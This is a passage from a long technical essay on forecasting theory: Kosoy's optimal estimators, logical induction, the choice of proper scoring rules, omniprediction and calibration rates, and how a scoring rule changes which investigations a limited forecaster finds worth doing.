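Dividing by 2t and setting t = √ε gives E[(f − y)·s] ≤ √ε. The same argument applies to −s, so the average product of the error and the test lies between −√ε and √ε. Kosoy calls this property orthogonality, by analogy with geometry, where the line from a point to the nearest point of a plane is perpendicular to every direction in the plane. This property is multiaccuracy with every efficient computation as a test. The rival needs a rough value of ε at each size, so the theorem allows it a very short advice string.

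Suppose an estimator checks only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. It assigns each number near 7614829 that passes about a 24% chance of being prime. One in seven of these numbers is a multiple of 7, and practically none of those are prime. If a test equals 1 on multiples of 7 and 0 elsewhere, the average product of the test and the forecast error is 0.24/7, or 0.034. Changing the forecasts for multiples of 7 to 0 reduces the expected Brier loss by 0.008.

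Orthogonality also implies optimality. For any rival g,

E[(f − y)²] = E[(g − y)²] − E[(f − g)²] + 2·E[(f − y)(f − g)].

The difference f − g between the predictor f and a rival g is an efficient test, so if no efficient test has an average product with f's errors above δ, no rival can beat f by more than 2δ.

### Calibration, sums and conditions

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Suppose an optimal estimator f puts a fraction α of the questions in some range, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and its forecasts there are too high by γ on average. A rival that subtracts γ from those forecasts lowers the expected loss by α·γ². Since no rival can lower the loss by more than ε, γ is at most √(ε/α). If ε is 0.0001, the forecasts are off by at most 0.02 on average in a range that contains a quarter of the questions, and by at most 0.1 in one that contains 1% of them. Here too, the rival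 may need γ supplied as advice.

The probability that a number has either of two mutually exclusive properties should equal the sum of the probabilities that it has each one. Suppose f₁ estimates whether a number has the first property and f₂ estimates whether it has the second. The error of f₁ + f₂, as an estimate of whether the number has either property, is the sum of the two errors. If no efficient test can detect a pattern in either error, none can detect a pattern in their sum, so f₁ + f₂ is an optimal estimator. Efficient reasoners can therefore be nearly coherent on average without searching for inconsistencies among their estimates.

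For conditional probabilities, let M be a condition on the questions, and let f(L given M) be an optimal estimator of property L for questions that satisfy M. Multiplying it by an optimal estimator f(M) should give the probability of L and M together. The error of the product is

f(M)·f(L given M) − y(M)·y(L) = (f(M) − y(M))·f(L given M) + y(M)·(f(L given M) − y(L)).

The first term is the error of f(M) multiplied by something efficiently computable, so no test can detect a pattern in it. The second is the error of f(L given M) on the questions that satisfy M, so no test can detect a pattern in that either. Kosoy also proves that dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives a good estimate of L given M, provided that M isn't too rare. For example, if the estimates for "L and M" and for M are 0.1 and 0.5, then 0.2 is a good estimate of L given M.

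Any two estimators that satisfy the orthogonality condition nearly agree. If f and g both do, then

E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − y)(f − g)] − E[(g − y)(f − g)],

and both terms on the right are negligible. If it is hard enough to tell which questions satisfy M, two conditional estimators also nearly agree on questions that don't satisfy it. Kosoy suggests that this gives a meaning to some "what if" questions about mathematics, which ordinary logic cannot answer because anything follows from a false premise.

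But this agreement holds only on average over the distribution. Two optimal estimators can assign any two probabilities to 7614829, so the theory doesn't establish 22% as the right answer for that plate.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems. In both, the estimator has a time budget separate from the size of the question, and its error has to be small only in a weaker sense than "negligible".

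The first theorem covers every problem, but it requires advice, which can be as short as the logarithm of the budget. For each size and budget, the advice is the best program that is short enough and fast enough. A rival may use a larger budget, such as the square of the estimator's. But the best achievable squared error is at most 0.25 and cannot fall below 0, so if we keep squaring the budget, at most 25 of the squarings can lower the error by more than 0.01. Kosoy's error condition averages over budgets in a way that gives each squaring the same weight, so a limited number of large shortfalls doesn't matter. They could still matter on a real computer, because squaring a budget of 1,000 steps 25 times gives a number with about 100 million digits.

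The second theorem applies when we can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. This is possible for the hard-core bit, because whoever picks a and b can compute both h(a) and the answer. The estimator needs no more advice than the generator. It generates solved examples, runs every short program on them, chooses the one with the lowest average squared error and applies it to the new question. With a budget of a million steps per run, it would try about a million programs of up to 19 bits on 130,321 examples. This could take about 10¹⁷ steps in total.

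Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose all yes-or-no questions of the same size k have the same answer. An algorithm given that answer as one bit of advice gets every question right. At each size, it gives the same answers as one of two algorithms that need no advice, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. An estimator that is optimal without advice must do nearly as well as both, so it must be nearly perfect. If no efficient algorithm can compute the answers, no such estimator exists.

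### Is squared error the only choice?

Kosoy gives two reasons for using squared error. The Brier score is proper, and squared error is supposedly the only scoring rule that is proper for expected values in general, not just for probabilities. The second reason, if true, would be strong, because the theory also covers questions with numerical answers, such as the last digit of a number's largest prime factor.

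However, the claim is false. Savage proved in 1971 that a whole family of losses elicits the mean, as *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recounts. Take any strictly convex function φ, and let the loss from reporting r when the quantity turns out to be Y be

L(r, Y) = φ(Y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)·(Y − r).

If Y has mean μ, reporting r instead of μ raises the expected loss by φ(μ) − φ(r) − φ′(r)·(μ − r). This is the height of φ at μ above its tangent line at r. It is positive unless r = μ, so the mean is always the unique best report. These losses are called Bregman divergences, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) notes that under mild conditions no other losses elicit the mean.

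Setting φ(t) = t² gives squared error, and setting φ(t) = t⁴ gives Y⁴ + 3r⁴ − 4r³Y, which also works for all real numbers. If Y is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the expected value of this second loss is 8 + 3r⁴ − 4r³, which is lowest at r = 1, the mean of Y. For positive quantities, φ(t) = −ln t gives Y/r − ln(Y/r) − 1. Economists regularly use this loss to grade forecasts of variance, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). Patton's exponentially weighted losses, under which different straight lines were best, also belong to the family. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) shows that Schervish's description of proper rules as mixtures over thresholds extends from probabilities to estimates of other quantities.

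Kosoy starts with a reasoner who knows only a few clues, which gives no reason to prefer squared error either. *Bregman variation of semimartingales* (2024) proves that the mean given the available information is optimal under every Bregman loss, including squared error.

The derivative of L with respect to r is (r − Y)·φ″(r), so if the loss depends only on the gap between r and Y, φ″ must be constant, which leaves only squared error. But that condition needs its own argument, because properness does not require the same gap to be penalized equally everywhere on the scale. A better defence of squared error is that it makes the proofs short, since most of them only expand a square. It is also bounded when the answers and estimates are, so rare mistakes cannot raise the average loss much.

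### What would change under the log score

An optimal estimator may give probability 0 to something true, as long as it does so rarely enough. Kosoy considers using a logarithmic error to prevent this, but says only that it "creates other difficulties".

An estimator that assigns probability 0 to the correct answer has infinite log loss, but it can make this mistake on a fraction 2^(−k) of the questions of size k and still be optimal under the Brier score.

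Forbidding forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 limits an efficient algorithm's log loss on any one question to a polynomial in k, because the algorithm only has time to write down a polynomial number of digits. Errors on a negligible fraction of questions then add only a negligible amount to its average log loss. But the existence theorems allow errors that shrink much more slowly. Suppose an estimator gives probability 2^(−k) to a true statement on one question in every k. These mistakes add less than 1/k to its average Brier loss, which vanishes as k grows. Each mistake has a log loss of k·ln 2, so together they add about 0.69 to the average log loss at every size, which is as much as the whole loss from always forecasting 0.5.

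The log score would still support most of the theory. Write the forecast as log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), and let the rival lower these by t·s. As a function of the log odds, the log loss has slope f − y and second derivative f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4. If no rival can gain more than ε, then

t·E[(f − y)·s] ≤ t²/8 + ε,

and setting t = √(8ε) gives E[(f − y)·s] ≤ √(ε/2). An estimator that is optimal under the log score therefore satisfies the orthogonality condition as well. The converse fails because of the rare but very costly mistakes above. Passing enough such tests does make a predictor nearly optimal under every bounded proper rule, as the next section shows, but the log score is not bounded.

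### Beliefs that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues define good probabilities for a resource-bounded reasoner without using a scoring rule. The reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language and revises them each day, while a slow process proves theorems one by one. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and let traders buy or sell at that price. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount.

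Suppose a reasoner keeps giving a probability of 0.2 to each claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", while only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells a share in each claim for 20 cents, and pays out $1 when the claim is true, gains 10 cents per share on average, so her profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to give about 0.1, if the digits have no pattern that a fast algorithm can find. Or suppose the reasoner repeatedly gives 0.6 to each of two claims that can't both be true, such as that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. A trader who sells a share in each receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The logical induction criterion weakens the traditional argument that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who breaks the probability axioms, because it counts only bookmakers who can compute their bets quickly.

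The two approaches are more similar than they look. A trader who buys s(x) shares at f(x) each makes a profit of s(x)·(y(x) − f(x)), so the orthogonality condition means that no efficient trader can make more than a negligible average profit per question. Kosoy derives this condition from the Brier score, but the condition itself doesn't include a scoring rule.

Kosoy's approach and logical induction differ in which questions they cover. Kosoy's approach needs a probability distribution over questions, and Kosoy prefers questions that a known amount of computation would settle. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist, or whether anyone ever could, so Kosoy doubts that a probability for that claim is meaningful. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to all such claims and doesn't need a distribution over questions.

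### Guarantees at a finite time

Neither definition restricts the probabilities a reasoner gives at any particular time. An estimator that gives 0.9 to every number with fewer than a billion digits can still be optimal, and a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or "with poor convergence bounds", and call their algorithm impractical.

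Kosoy's inequalities are more useful in practice because they hold at each size separately. If no program on some list beats f by more than ε on nine-digit numbers, then f is calibrated there to within √(ε/α) in any range of forecasts that contains a fraction α of the questions, provided the list includes the corrected versions of f. We can also estimate ε from solved examples. Suppose we test all programs of up to 19 bits on 130,321 random examples and choose the one with the lowest average Brier loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, we can be 99% confident that its expected loss is within 0.02 of the best program's. This guarantee is weak, because a gap of 0.02 still allows forecasts to be off by 0.28 on average in a range that contains a quarter of the questions, and a program of 20 bits might do much better.

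Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, so under the log score we would have to clip the forecasts first. With clipping at 0.001, the loss can be as high as 6.9, and we would need about 48 times as many examples to get the same margin.

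## Can one bounded predictor be good under every proper rule?

Forecasters C and D were both perfectly calibrated. C could tell the close calls apart and did better under the Brier score, while D could tell the long shots apart and did better under the log score. Suppose a third forecaster sees only their forecasts. She groups the questions by their pair of forecasts and reports how often the event happened in each group. There are four groups, one for each true probability, so she does better than both C and D under every strictly proper rule.

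In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) say that a forecaster "calibeats" a rival if her loss is no higher than the rival's would be if each of the rival's forecasts were replaced with the frequency of events that followed it. Calibeating a rival under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating the rival under other rules. Foster and Hart give an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters where this fails under the spherical score. C and D are another example, since C calibeats D under the Brier score but not under the log score. Foster and Hart prove that the guarantee extends to every bounded proper rule if the forecaster matches the loss from grouping the cases by her own forecasts and the rival's together.

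Joint grouping soon runs out of data, because ten forecasters who each use ten different probabilities can produce ten billion groups. Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues defined a more practical goal in 2022. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for a comparison class and a family of proper rules if, for every rule L in the family and every rival g in the class,

E[L(Y, f(X))] ≤ E[L(Y, g(X))] + ε.

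The predictor f doesn't have to belong to the comparison class, and often it can't. In the example where the true probability rose with the angle around a corner, an omnipredictor for the class of logistic regressions would have to match the performance of the regression tailored to a threshold of 0.3 at that threshold, and of the one tailored to 0.7 at 0.7, but no single logistic regression can do both.

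### Replacing real outcomes with simulated ones

The proof that such predictors exist without perfect knowledge of p*(X) is short. Let Δ(t) = L(1, t) − L(0, t), the loss from forecasting t if the event happens minus the loss if it doesn't. For the Brier score, Δ(t) is 1 − 2t. The loss from forecasting t is L(0, t) + Y·Δ(t).

Now replace each real outcome Y with a simulated outcome Y′, which equals 1 with probability f(X). The average loss of a rival g changes by

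E[L(Y, g(X))] − E[L(Y′, g(X))] = E[(Y − f(X))·Δ(g(X))].

If f's errors are uncorrelated with Δ(g(X)), the rival has the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes. If they are also uncorrelated with Δ(f(X)), the same is true of f. Then

E[L(Y, f(X))] = E[L(Y′, f(X))] ≤ E[L(Y′, g(X))] = E[L(Y, g(X))].

The middle step follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule, because f(X) is the true probability of the simulated outcome. If the two average products are at most α and β in absolute value, f's average score is at most α + β worse than g's.

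The condition on Δ(f(X)) is a form of calibration, since the test depends only on the forecast. The condition on Δ(g(X)) is multiaccuracy, with one test for each rival and rule. Learning theorists call the combination calibrated multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues originally used a stronger property, multicalibration. It requires the errors to be uncorrelated with every test even among cases that received the same forecast. If each test is an indicator for one town, multicalibration means that in every town it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and likewise for every other forecast.

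The concert organiser cancels when the probability of rain is above 0.2, so her Δ is 0.8 for forecasts below 0.2 and −0.2 for forecasts above it. She does at least as well with f as with g if f is right on average over three sets of days: all days, the days when f is above 0.2, and the days when g is above 0.2. Every bounded proper rule is a mixture of threshold rules like hers, so a predictor that meets these conditions at every threshold and for every rival g is an omnipredictor for all such rules.

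### When fitting one rule is enough

A predictor can pass these tests even if nobody designed it to. Suppose f has the lowest Brier loss in a class of permitted predictors that also contains f plus a small multiple of any of the tests. If no such correction lowers the Brier loss by more than ε, then the average product of any test with f's errors is at most √ε, by the argument already given for efficient estimators. So f's loss exceeds any rival's by at most 2√ε under any proper rule with losses between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.0001, this bound is 0.02. Fitting with the log score and correcting the log odds gives a bound of 1.4√ε instead. If the permitted class is this rich, the choice between these two rules for fitting matters little, as long as users' own losses are bounded.

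The choice of rule does matter when the class of predictors is narrow. The forecaster who believes 5% but can answer only 1% or 10% will say 1% under the Brier score. Her answer is four points too low on average, and the simplest test would detect this, but she can correct it only by jumping nine points to 10%. Logistic regression has the same problem, because adding a test to its forecasts usually gives a curve that is no longer logistic.

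Jarosław Błasiok, Parikshit Gopalan, Lunjia Hu and Preetum Nakkiran asked in 2023 when minimising a single proper loss makes a model calibrated. They considered corrections that replace f with f + s(f), where s lies between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than the forecast itself. The smooth calibration error c is the largest average product of the model's errors with any such s. The correction changes the Brier loss by

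E[s(f)²] − 2·E[(Y − f)·s(f)].

So no correction can reduce the loss by more than 2c. Multiplying the s with the largest average product by c gives a correction that reduces the loss by at least 2c² − c² = c². If G is the largest possible reduction from any of these corrections, then c² ≤ G ≤ 2c. A model is therefore close to smoothly calibrated exactly when no smooth relabelling of its forecasts would improve its loss much. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why large neural networks trained on a proper loss are often calibrated, since a slightly larger network could make the correction. They prove a similar result for the log score, with corrections to the log odds.

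This is only a partial explanation, because smooth calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions for every user. Suppose half of all days are wet, and a forecaster says 0.499 before every wet day and 0.501 before every dry one. Her smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005, but anyone who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 0.5 makes the wrong decision every day. Perfect calibration would rule this out. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) credits Foster and Vohra (1998) with the result that a perfectly calibrated predictor is optimal for all proper losses, meaning that no relabelling of its forecasts can do better. But a constant forecast of the base rate is also perfectly calibrated, so doing well against better-informed rivals still requires multiaccuracy.

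### How much data omniprediction needs

The weight function of a proper rule integrates to L(1, 0) + L(0, 1), so a rule with losses between 0 and 1 has a total weight of at most 2. A predictor's shortfall under such a rule is therefore at most twice its largest shortfall at any single threshold, so a predictor that does well at every threshold does well under every such rule.

Gibbs and Tibshirani turn this into a method by fitting a separate model for each of many thresholds and then reconciling the results. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, one model predicts whether the probability is above 0.2 and the other predicts whether it is above 0.6. The combined forecast is above 0.6 if both models put the probability above their thresholds, below 0.2 if both put it below, and between 0.2 and 0.6 if only the first puts it above. The models contradict each other only when the first puts the probability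 below 0.2 and the second puts it above 0.6. In that case, the method chooses the range based on how often the event happened when the models disagreed in this way.

The predictor does worse than the best rival in the comparison class by about √(V/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of cases and V is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. For linear classifiers with d inputs and an intercept, V is d + 1. The same rate is the best possible for a single yes/no decision, so covering all bounded proper rules requires almost no extra data.

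Calibrated multiaccuracy is harder to achieve. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of n^(−2/5), even with only one multiaccuracy test. Checking whether a forecast of 0.37 is calibrated requires many cases with exactly that forecast, so the predictor should use few distinct values, but it needs many to capture how the true probability varies with the inputs.

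The next table compares these rates, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the class. The multicalibration rate comes from *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026).

| Goal | Error with n cases | Cases needed for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction for bounded proper rules | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, at best | n^(−2/5) | 100,000 |
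| Multicalibration | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Estimating p*(X) from ten inputs | n^(−1/12) | 10²⁴ |

Gibbs and Tibshirani conclude that algorithms that aim for multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy must waste data if the goal is omniprediction. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, object that this holds only when calibration is measured by expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gap between each distinct forecast and the frequency of events that followed it. A weaker measure, which Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim call proper calibration, can be combined with multiaccuracy at the faster rate. Both sides' mathematics is right, but the objection seems to me decisive about what omniprediction needs, because the proof above uses only the average product of the errors with Δ(f(X)), not the gap at each separate forecast.

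Many of the algorithms that reach the best rates are randomised, so two patients with identical records can get different forecasts. Fixing the random choices in advance can make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated. In an example from Noarov and Roth, there are two equally common types of case. The event never happens in the first type and always happens in the second. For the first type, a predictor forecasts 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time. For the second type, it does the reverse. It is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in a third of the cases where it forecasts 1/3 and in two thirds of the cases where it forecasts 2/3. But if each type always gets the same one of these two forecasts, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

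To avoid this problem, Noarov and Roth estimate a range for each case's true probability, which is narrow for cases that recur often in the data, and randomise only within or near it. Fixing the random choices then does little harm. Their deterministic predictors need about 1/ε³ cases for multicalibration, down from about 1/ε⁶ for earlier ones, and about 1/ε² for omniprediction. Both rates match those of the best randomised methods up to logarithmic factors. Gibbs and Tibshirani's method also avoids randomness, but it covers only proper losses.

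### Omnipredictors that get the average wrong

Casacuberta and colleagues show that an omnipredictor doesn't have to pass the tests in the proof. Suppose X is a string of several random bits, and the event happens when the number of 1s is odd. Each rival forecasts 0 or 1 based on one bit. A single bit carries no information about the event, so a constant forecast of 1/2 is multicalibrated and beats all the rivals.

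Now suppose we change the forecast to 1 whenever the event is going to happen and leave it at 1/2 otherwise. Every change moves the forecast toward the truth, which never raises the expected loss under a proper rule, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 3/4, while the event happens only half the time.

An identity in Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, explains how this is possible. For any proper rule, f's loss minus g's loss equals

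(Y − f)·(Δ(f) − Δ(g)) − (the excess loss of g if f were the true probability).

The tests in the proof force the first term to average about zero, but omniprediction only requires its average to be no larger than the second term's. In this example, under the Brier score and against a rival that always predicts 0, the first term averages 0.25 and the second averages 0.625, so the predictor wins by 0.375 despite its bias.

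A stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability, excludes such predictors. It requires f's advantage over each rival to be about the same on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from f's own probabilities. The biased predictor fails this requirement because its advantage over the rival that always predicts 0 is 0.625 on simulated outcomes but 0.375 on real ones.

Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this property requires calibrated multiaccuracy if the comparison class includes constant forecasts. Under the Brier score, a rival that always forecasts 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 whatever the outcome. If f's advantage over that rival is the same on real and simulated outcomes, f's loss must also be the same on both, which is the calibration condition. Subtracting f's loss from the comparison with any other rival then gives the multiaccuracy condition. The proof works for any rule under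 which some forecast has the same loss whether or not the event happens. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome makes almost any rule meet this requirement.

Someone who only wants good decisions can therefore accept a weaker guarantee, which may be easier to achieve, than the one most algorithms provide. Estimating losses in advance from the forecasts also requires the calibration condition.

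### Forecasting for an unknown bettor

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster who has no inputs and makes no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. She forecasts rain on each of T days and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Her regret under a rule is her total loss minus the total loss from forecasting the overall proportion of wet days every day. Her U-calibration error is her largest regret under any proper rule with losses between −1 and 1.

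A good Brier score does not guarantee that this error is small. Suppose half the days are wet, and a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. Her average Brier loss is 0.20 a day, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. A bettor uses the forecasts to choose between two bets. Betting on rain wins 90 cents if it rains and loses 10 cents if it doesn't. Betting against rain loses 90 cents if it rains and wins 10 cents if it doesn't. With the constant forecast, the bettor always bets on rain and gains an average of 40 cents a day. With the forecaster's predictions, the bettor gains only 30 cents.

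The same happens to anyone with a threshold below 0.2 or above 0.8, while people with thresholds in between benefit from her forecasts. If she had said 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, nobody would have lost by following her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper rule has this weakness. A forecaster can match the constant forecast under that rule and still have regret proportional to T under another.

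V-shaped rules provide a way to measure the U-calibration error. Each puts all its weight at one threshold v, like the elementary scores in a Murphy diagram. An honest forecaster with probability p expects a loss of −|p − v|, so the graph of her expected loss is an upside-down V with its point at v. The largest regret under any V-shaped rule is at least half the U-calibration error, and it can be found by checking only the thresholds between the forecasts she has made.

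The forecaster has to randomise. Otherwise, in the worst case, it could rain whenever her forecast was below one half and stay dry whenever it was not, and someone with a threshold of one half would always be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm forecasts the average of past outcomes plus random noise that shrinks over time. If T is 10,000 days, the noise is typically around 0.01 to 0.02 halfway through. The noise is distributed so that each decision maker takes each action with the probability that Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, would give it for that person's stakes. The expected U-calibration error grows like √T, which is the best possible rate even for a forecaster who knows the user's stakes.

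Ordinary calibration error grows faster. For each distinct forecast p, its cumulative version takes the gap between the number of events on the days p was forecast and p times the number of those days, then adds up these gaps. No bounded user's regret is more than four times this sum, so keeping the sum small keeps every such user's regret small. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 how to keep it to the order of T^(2/3). *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount and proved that it cannot go below 0.54389. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, made the improvement computationally efficient, and Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.66294. Over a million days, ignoring constants,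 T^0.66294 is about 9,500 and the lower bound is about 1,800, while √T is 1,000.

Much of the difference arises because a small change in forecasts can greatly increase calibration error. If a forecaster says 0.5 every day and half of the T days are wet, her calibration error is zero. If she moves each forecast toward that day's outcome by a different tiny amount, her loss does not rise under any proper rule, but every forecast is now unique and her calibration error jumps to about T/2. Measures that change only slightly when forecasts shift slightly avoid this problem, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that the best rate for smooth calibration error is about √T.

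A U-calibrated forecaster can still make forecasts that some users would gain by relabelling. Suppose it rains on the first half of T days and then stays dry, and a forecaster reports the running average. Her total Brier loss is about T/4, the same as for a constant forecast of 0.5, and in the limit she matches that forecast under every bounded proper rule. But in the dry half her forecasts fall slowly from 1 to 0.5, and a user who treated them as 0 would do far better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a forecaster is badly calibrated, some user could gain by relabelling her forecasts in this way. They think this matters most when an opponent chooses the outcomes strategically, and see no clear benefit from full calibration for something like the weather.

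### More than two outcomes

When there are several possible outcomes, thresholds no longer describe every proper rule. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of rules with finitely many parameters can replace the V-shaped rules. They also show that a forecaster can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still mislead users.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives parties A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 in some order, and all six orders are equally common. C's stated probability is always right. When the forecasts for A, B and C are (0.30, 0.33, 0.37), (0.33, 0.37, 0.30) or (0.37, 0.30, 0.33), A's true probability is 0.30 higher than stated and B's is 0.30 lower. In the other three orders, A's is 0.30 lower and B's is 0.30 higher. When A's forecast is 0.30, its true probability is 0.60 half the time and 0 the other half, so that forecast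 is calibrated, as are all the others for each party. But suppose someone makes even bets between A and B, with no money changing hands if C wins. Betting on whichever of the two has the higher forecast loses about 15 cents per dollar on average, while always betting on A breaks even.

Kleinberg and colleagues still find an algorithm whose expected regret under any one bounded rule is of order K√T for K outcomes. The best calibration algorithms they cite have errors of order T^(K/(K + 1)), which is nearly proportional to T for ten outcomes. The problem is harder when the predictor also receives inputs. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) defines omniprediction for any number of classes, for forecasts made one at a time and learning from a fixed sample, but Liu and colleagues note that the data required often grows exponentially with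 the number of classes.

### Bounded rules and the log score

Most of these guarantees assume bounded losses, which leaves out the log score. Its Δ(t) is ln((1 − t)/t), which is 6.9 at a forecast of 0.001 and 13.8 at one in a million. When a test has no upper limit, the average product of the errors and the test can be large even if the errors are tiny or very rare, and no finite sample can rule this out. Clipping forecasts at 0.001 caps the log loss at 6.9, but a predictor that trails its rivals by at most 0.01 under rules with losses between 0 and 1 could still trail them by 0.069 under the clipped log score.

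A bound on the losses doesn't always guarantee low regret, though. Liu and colleagues consider a forecaster who sees an input x each day before forecasting and competes with two rivals, one who forecasts x and one who forecasts x + 1/4. They prove that for any forecaster there is a sequence of inputs and outcomes, and a proper rule with losses between 0 and 1, under which her expected regret over T days is at least T/12.

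In the construction, fair coin flips determine the outcomes, and each new input depends on the earlier flips, as in a binary search. When the sequence is over, some threshold θ separates the inputs on wet days from those on dry days. The first rival therefore has no loss under the rule with threshold θ, and the second has none under the rule with threshold θ + 1/4. To match both, the forecaster would have to forecast above θ + 1/4 on wet days and below θ on dry days, which would mean predicting the coin flips.

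The construction needs rivals whose probabilities can have unlimited precision. If the rivals can use only a fixed set of probabilities, such as whole percentages, a method by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim keeps regret to about √T under all bounded proper rules. The impossibility is also consistent with Gibbs and Tibshirani's result, because they assume that cases are independent draws from one distribution.

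Liu and colleagues get a better guarantee for mixable rules, including the unclipped log score. Such a rule's weight is never more than a constant multiple of the log score's, so an adversary can't concentrate it all at a point chosen afterwards. Their algorithm keeps regret under every mixable proper rule to about T^(1/3), with a constant that depends on the rule, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. An extended version also keeps regret under the Brier and log scores below a constant, as Chernov and Vovk's method does.

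The forecaster clips her reports to stay about 1/(2T) away from 0 and 1, but her rivals don't have to. Under the log score, a rival who reports 0 every day and is always right gains at most about 1/(2T) a day by not clipping, or about 0.5 over the whole sequence.

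## How does the rule change what a limited forecaster works out and reports?

The previous sections mostly took the forecaster's evidence as given, but she also decides what to look into and when to stop. All proper rules reward honest reports, but they differ in how much they reward her for improving her belief, so a forecaster with little time may work out different things under different rules.

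### What an investigation is worth

Suppose the forecaster has time to investigate only one of two questions. She gives the first a probability of 50%, and investigation X would move this to 40% or 60%, with equal chances. She gives the second a probability of 5%, and investigation Y would move this to 0% or 10%, with equal chances.

An honest forecaster with belief p expects a loss of H(p), which is p(1 − p) for the Brier score and Shannon entropy for the log score. An investigation is worth the amount by which it lowers her expected loss, which is H(p) minus the average of H over the beliefs she might hold afterward.

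| Investigation | Expected Brier gain | Expected log gain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01 | 0.6931 − 0.6730 = 0.020 |
| Y | 0.0475 − (0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.0025 | 0.1985 − (0 + 0.3251)/2 = 0.036 |

The forecaster should investigate X under the Brier score, where X is worth four times as much as Y. Under the log score she should investigate Y, which is worth almost twice as much as X.

The Brier gain is always the variance of the new belief, here 0.1² and 0.05², so it depends only on how far the belief moves. To see why the log gain differs, consider the crowd of decision makers, each with their own threshold t. X helps only people with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, because nobody else would change their decision. The average saving rises from zero at 0.4 to 0.05 at a threshold of 0.5 and falls back to zero at 0.6. Y helps only people with thresholds below 0.1, and the saving peaks at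 0.025 for a threshold of 0.05. If G(t) is the average saving at threshold t, the investigation is worth

∫ from 0 to 1 of G(t)·w(t) dt.

The Brier score's weight is 2 everywhere. The log score's weight averages about 4 over the people X helps and about 29 over those Y helps, and this difference more than makes up for Y's smaller savings.

One investigation therefore ranks at least as high as another under every proper rule only if it saves at least as much at every threshold. Neither X nor Y saves at least as much as the other at every threshold, because they help different people.

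When both investigations concern the same event, this test is equivalent to a condition that the statistician David Blackwell established in the early 1950s. Investigation A is at least as good as B for every decision maker exactly when B's result is a garbled version of A's, meaning that someone who knew only A's result could imitate B's by adding random noise. For example, suppose A would move a belief of 50% to 30% or 70%, and B would move it to 40% or 60%. If a messenger passes on A's result correctly three quarters of the time and reverses it otherwise, a report of "70%" should lead to a belief of 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. B is therefore no better than A with an unreliable messenger, and no proper rule can rank it above A.

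In Levinstein's example, neither enquiry is a garbled version of the other. Finding out who pitched never raises the credence above 0.75, so it doesn't help someone with a threshold of 0.9. The enquiry that occasionally reveals the result does help that person, but someone with a threshold of 0.5 gains more from finding out who pitched.

### Paying for more precise forecasts

Doubling a scoring rule doubles what every investigation is worth, so comparing rules as incentives requires putting them on the same scale.

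In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) study an expert who has to predict a coin flip. The coin lands heads with probability p, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The expert can first flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. She is then rewarded under a proper rule for her prediction of one more flip. After n practice flips with k heads, her probability for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). They scale each rule so that an expert who always says 0.5 expects to earn 0 and one who knows p earns 1 on average.

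The model resembles weather forecasting in which a computer runs a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 60% of the runs, the forecast is about a 60% chance of rain. More runs make the forecast more precise but take more computing time.

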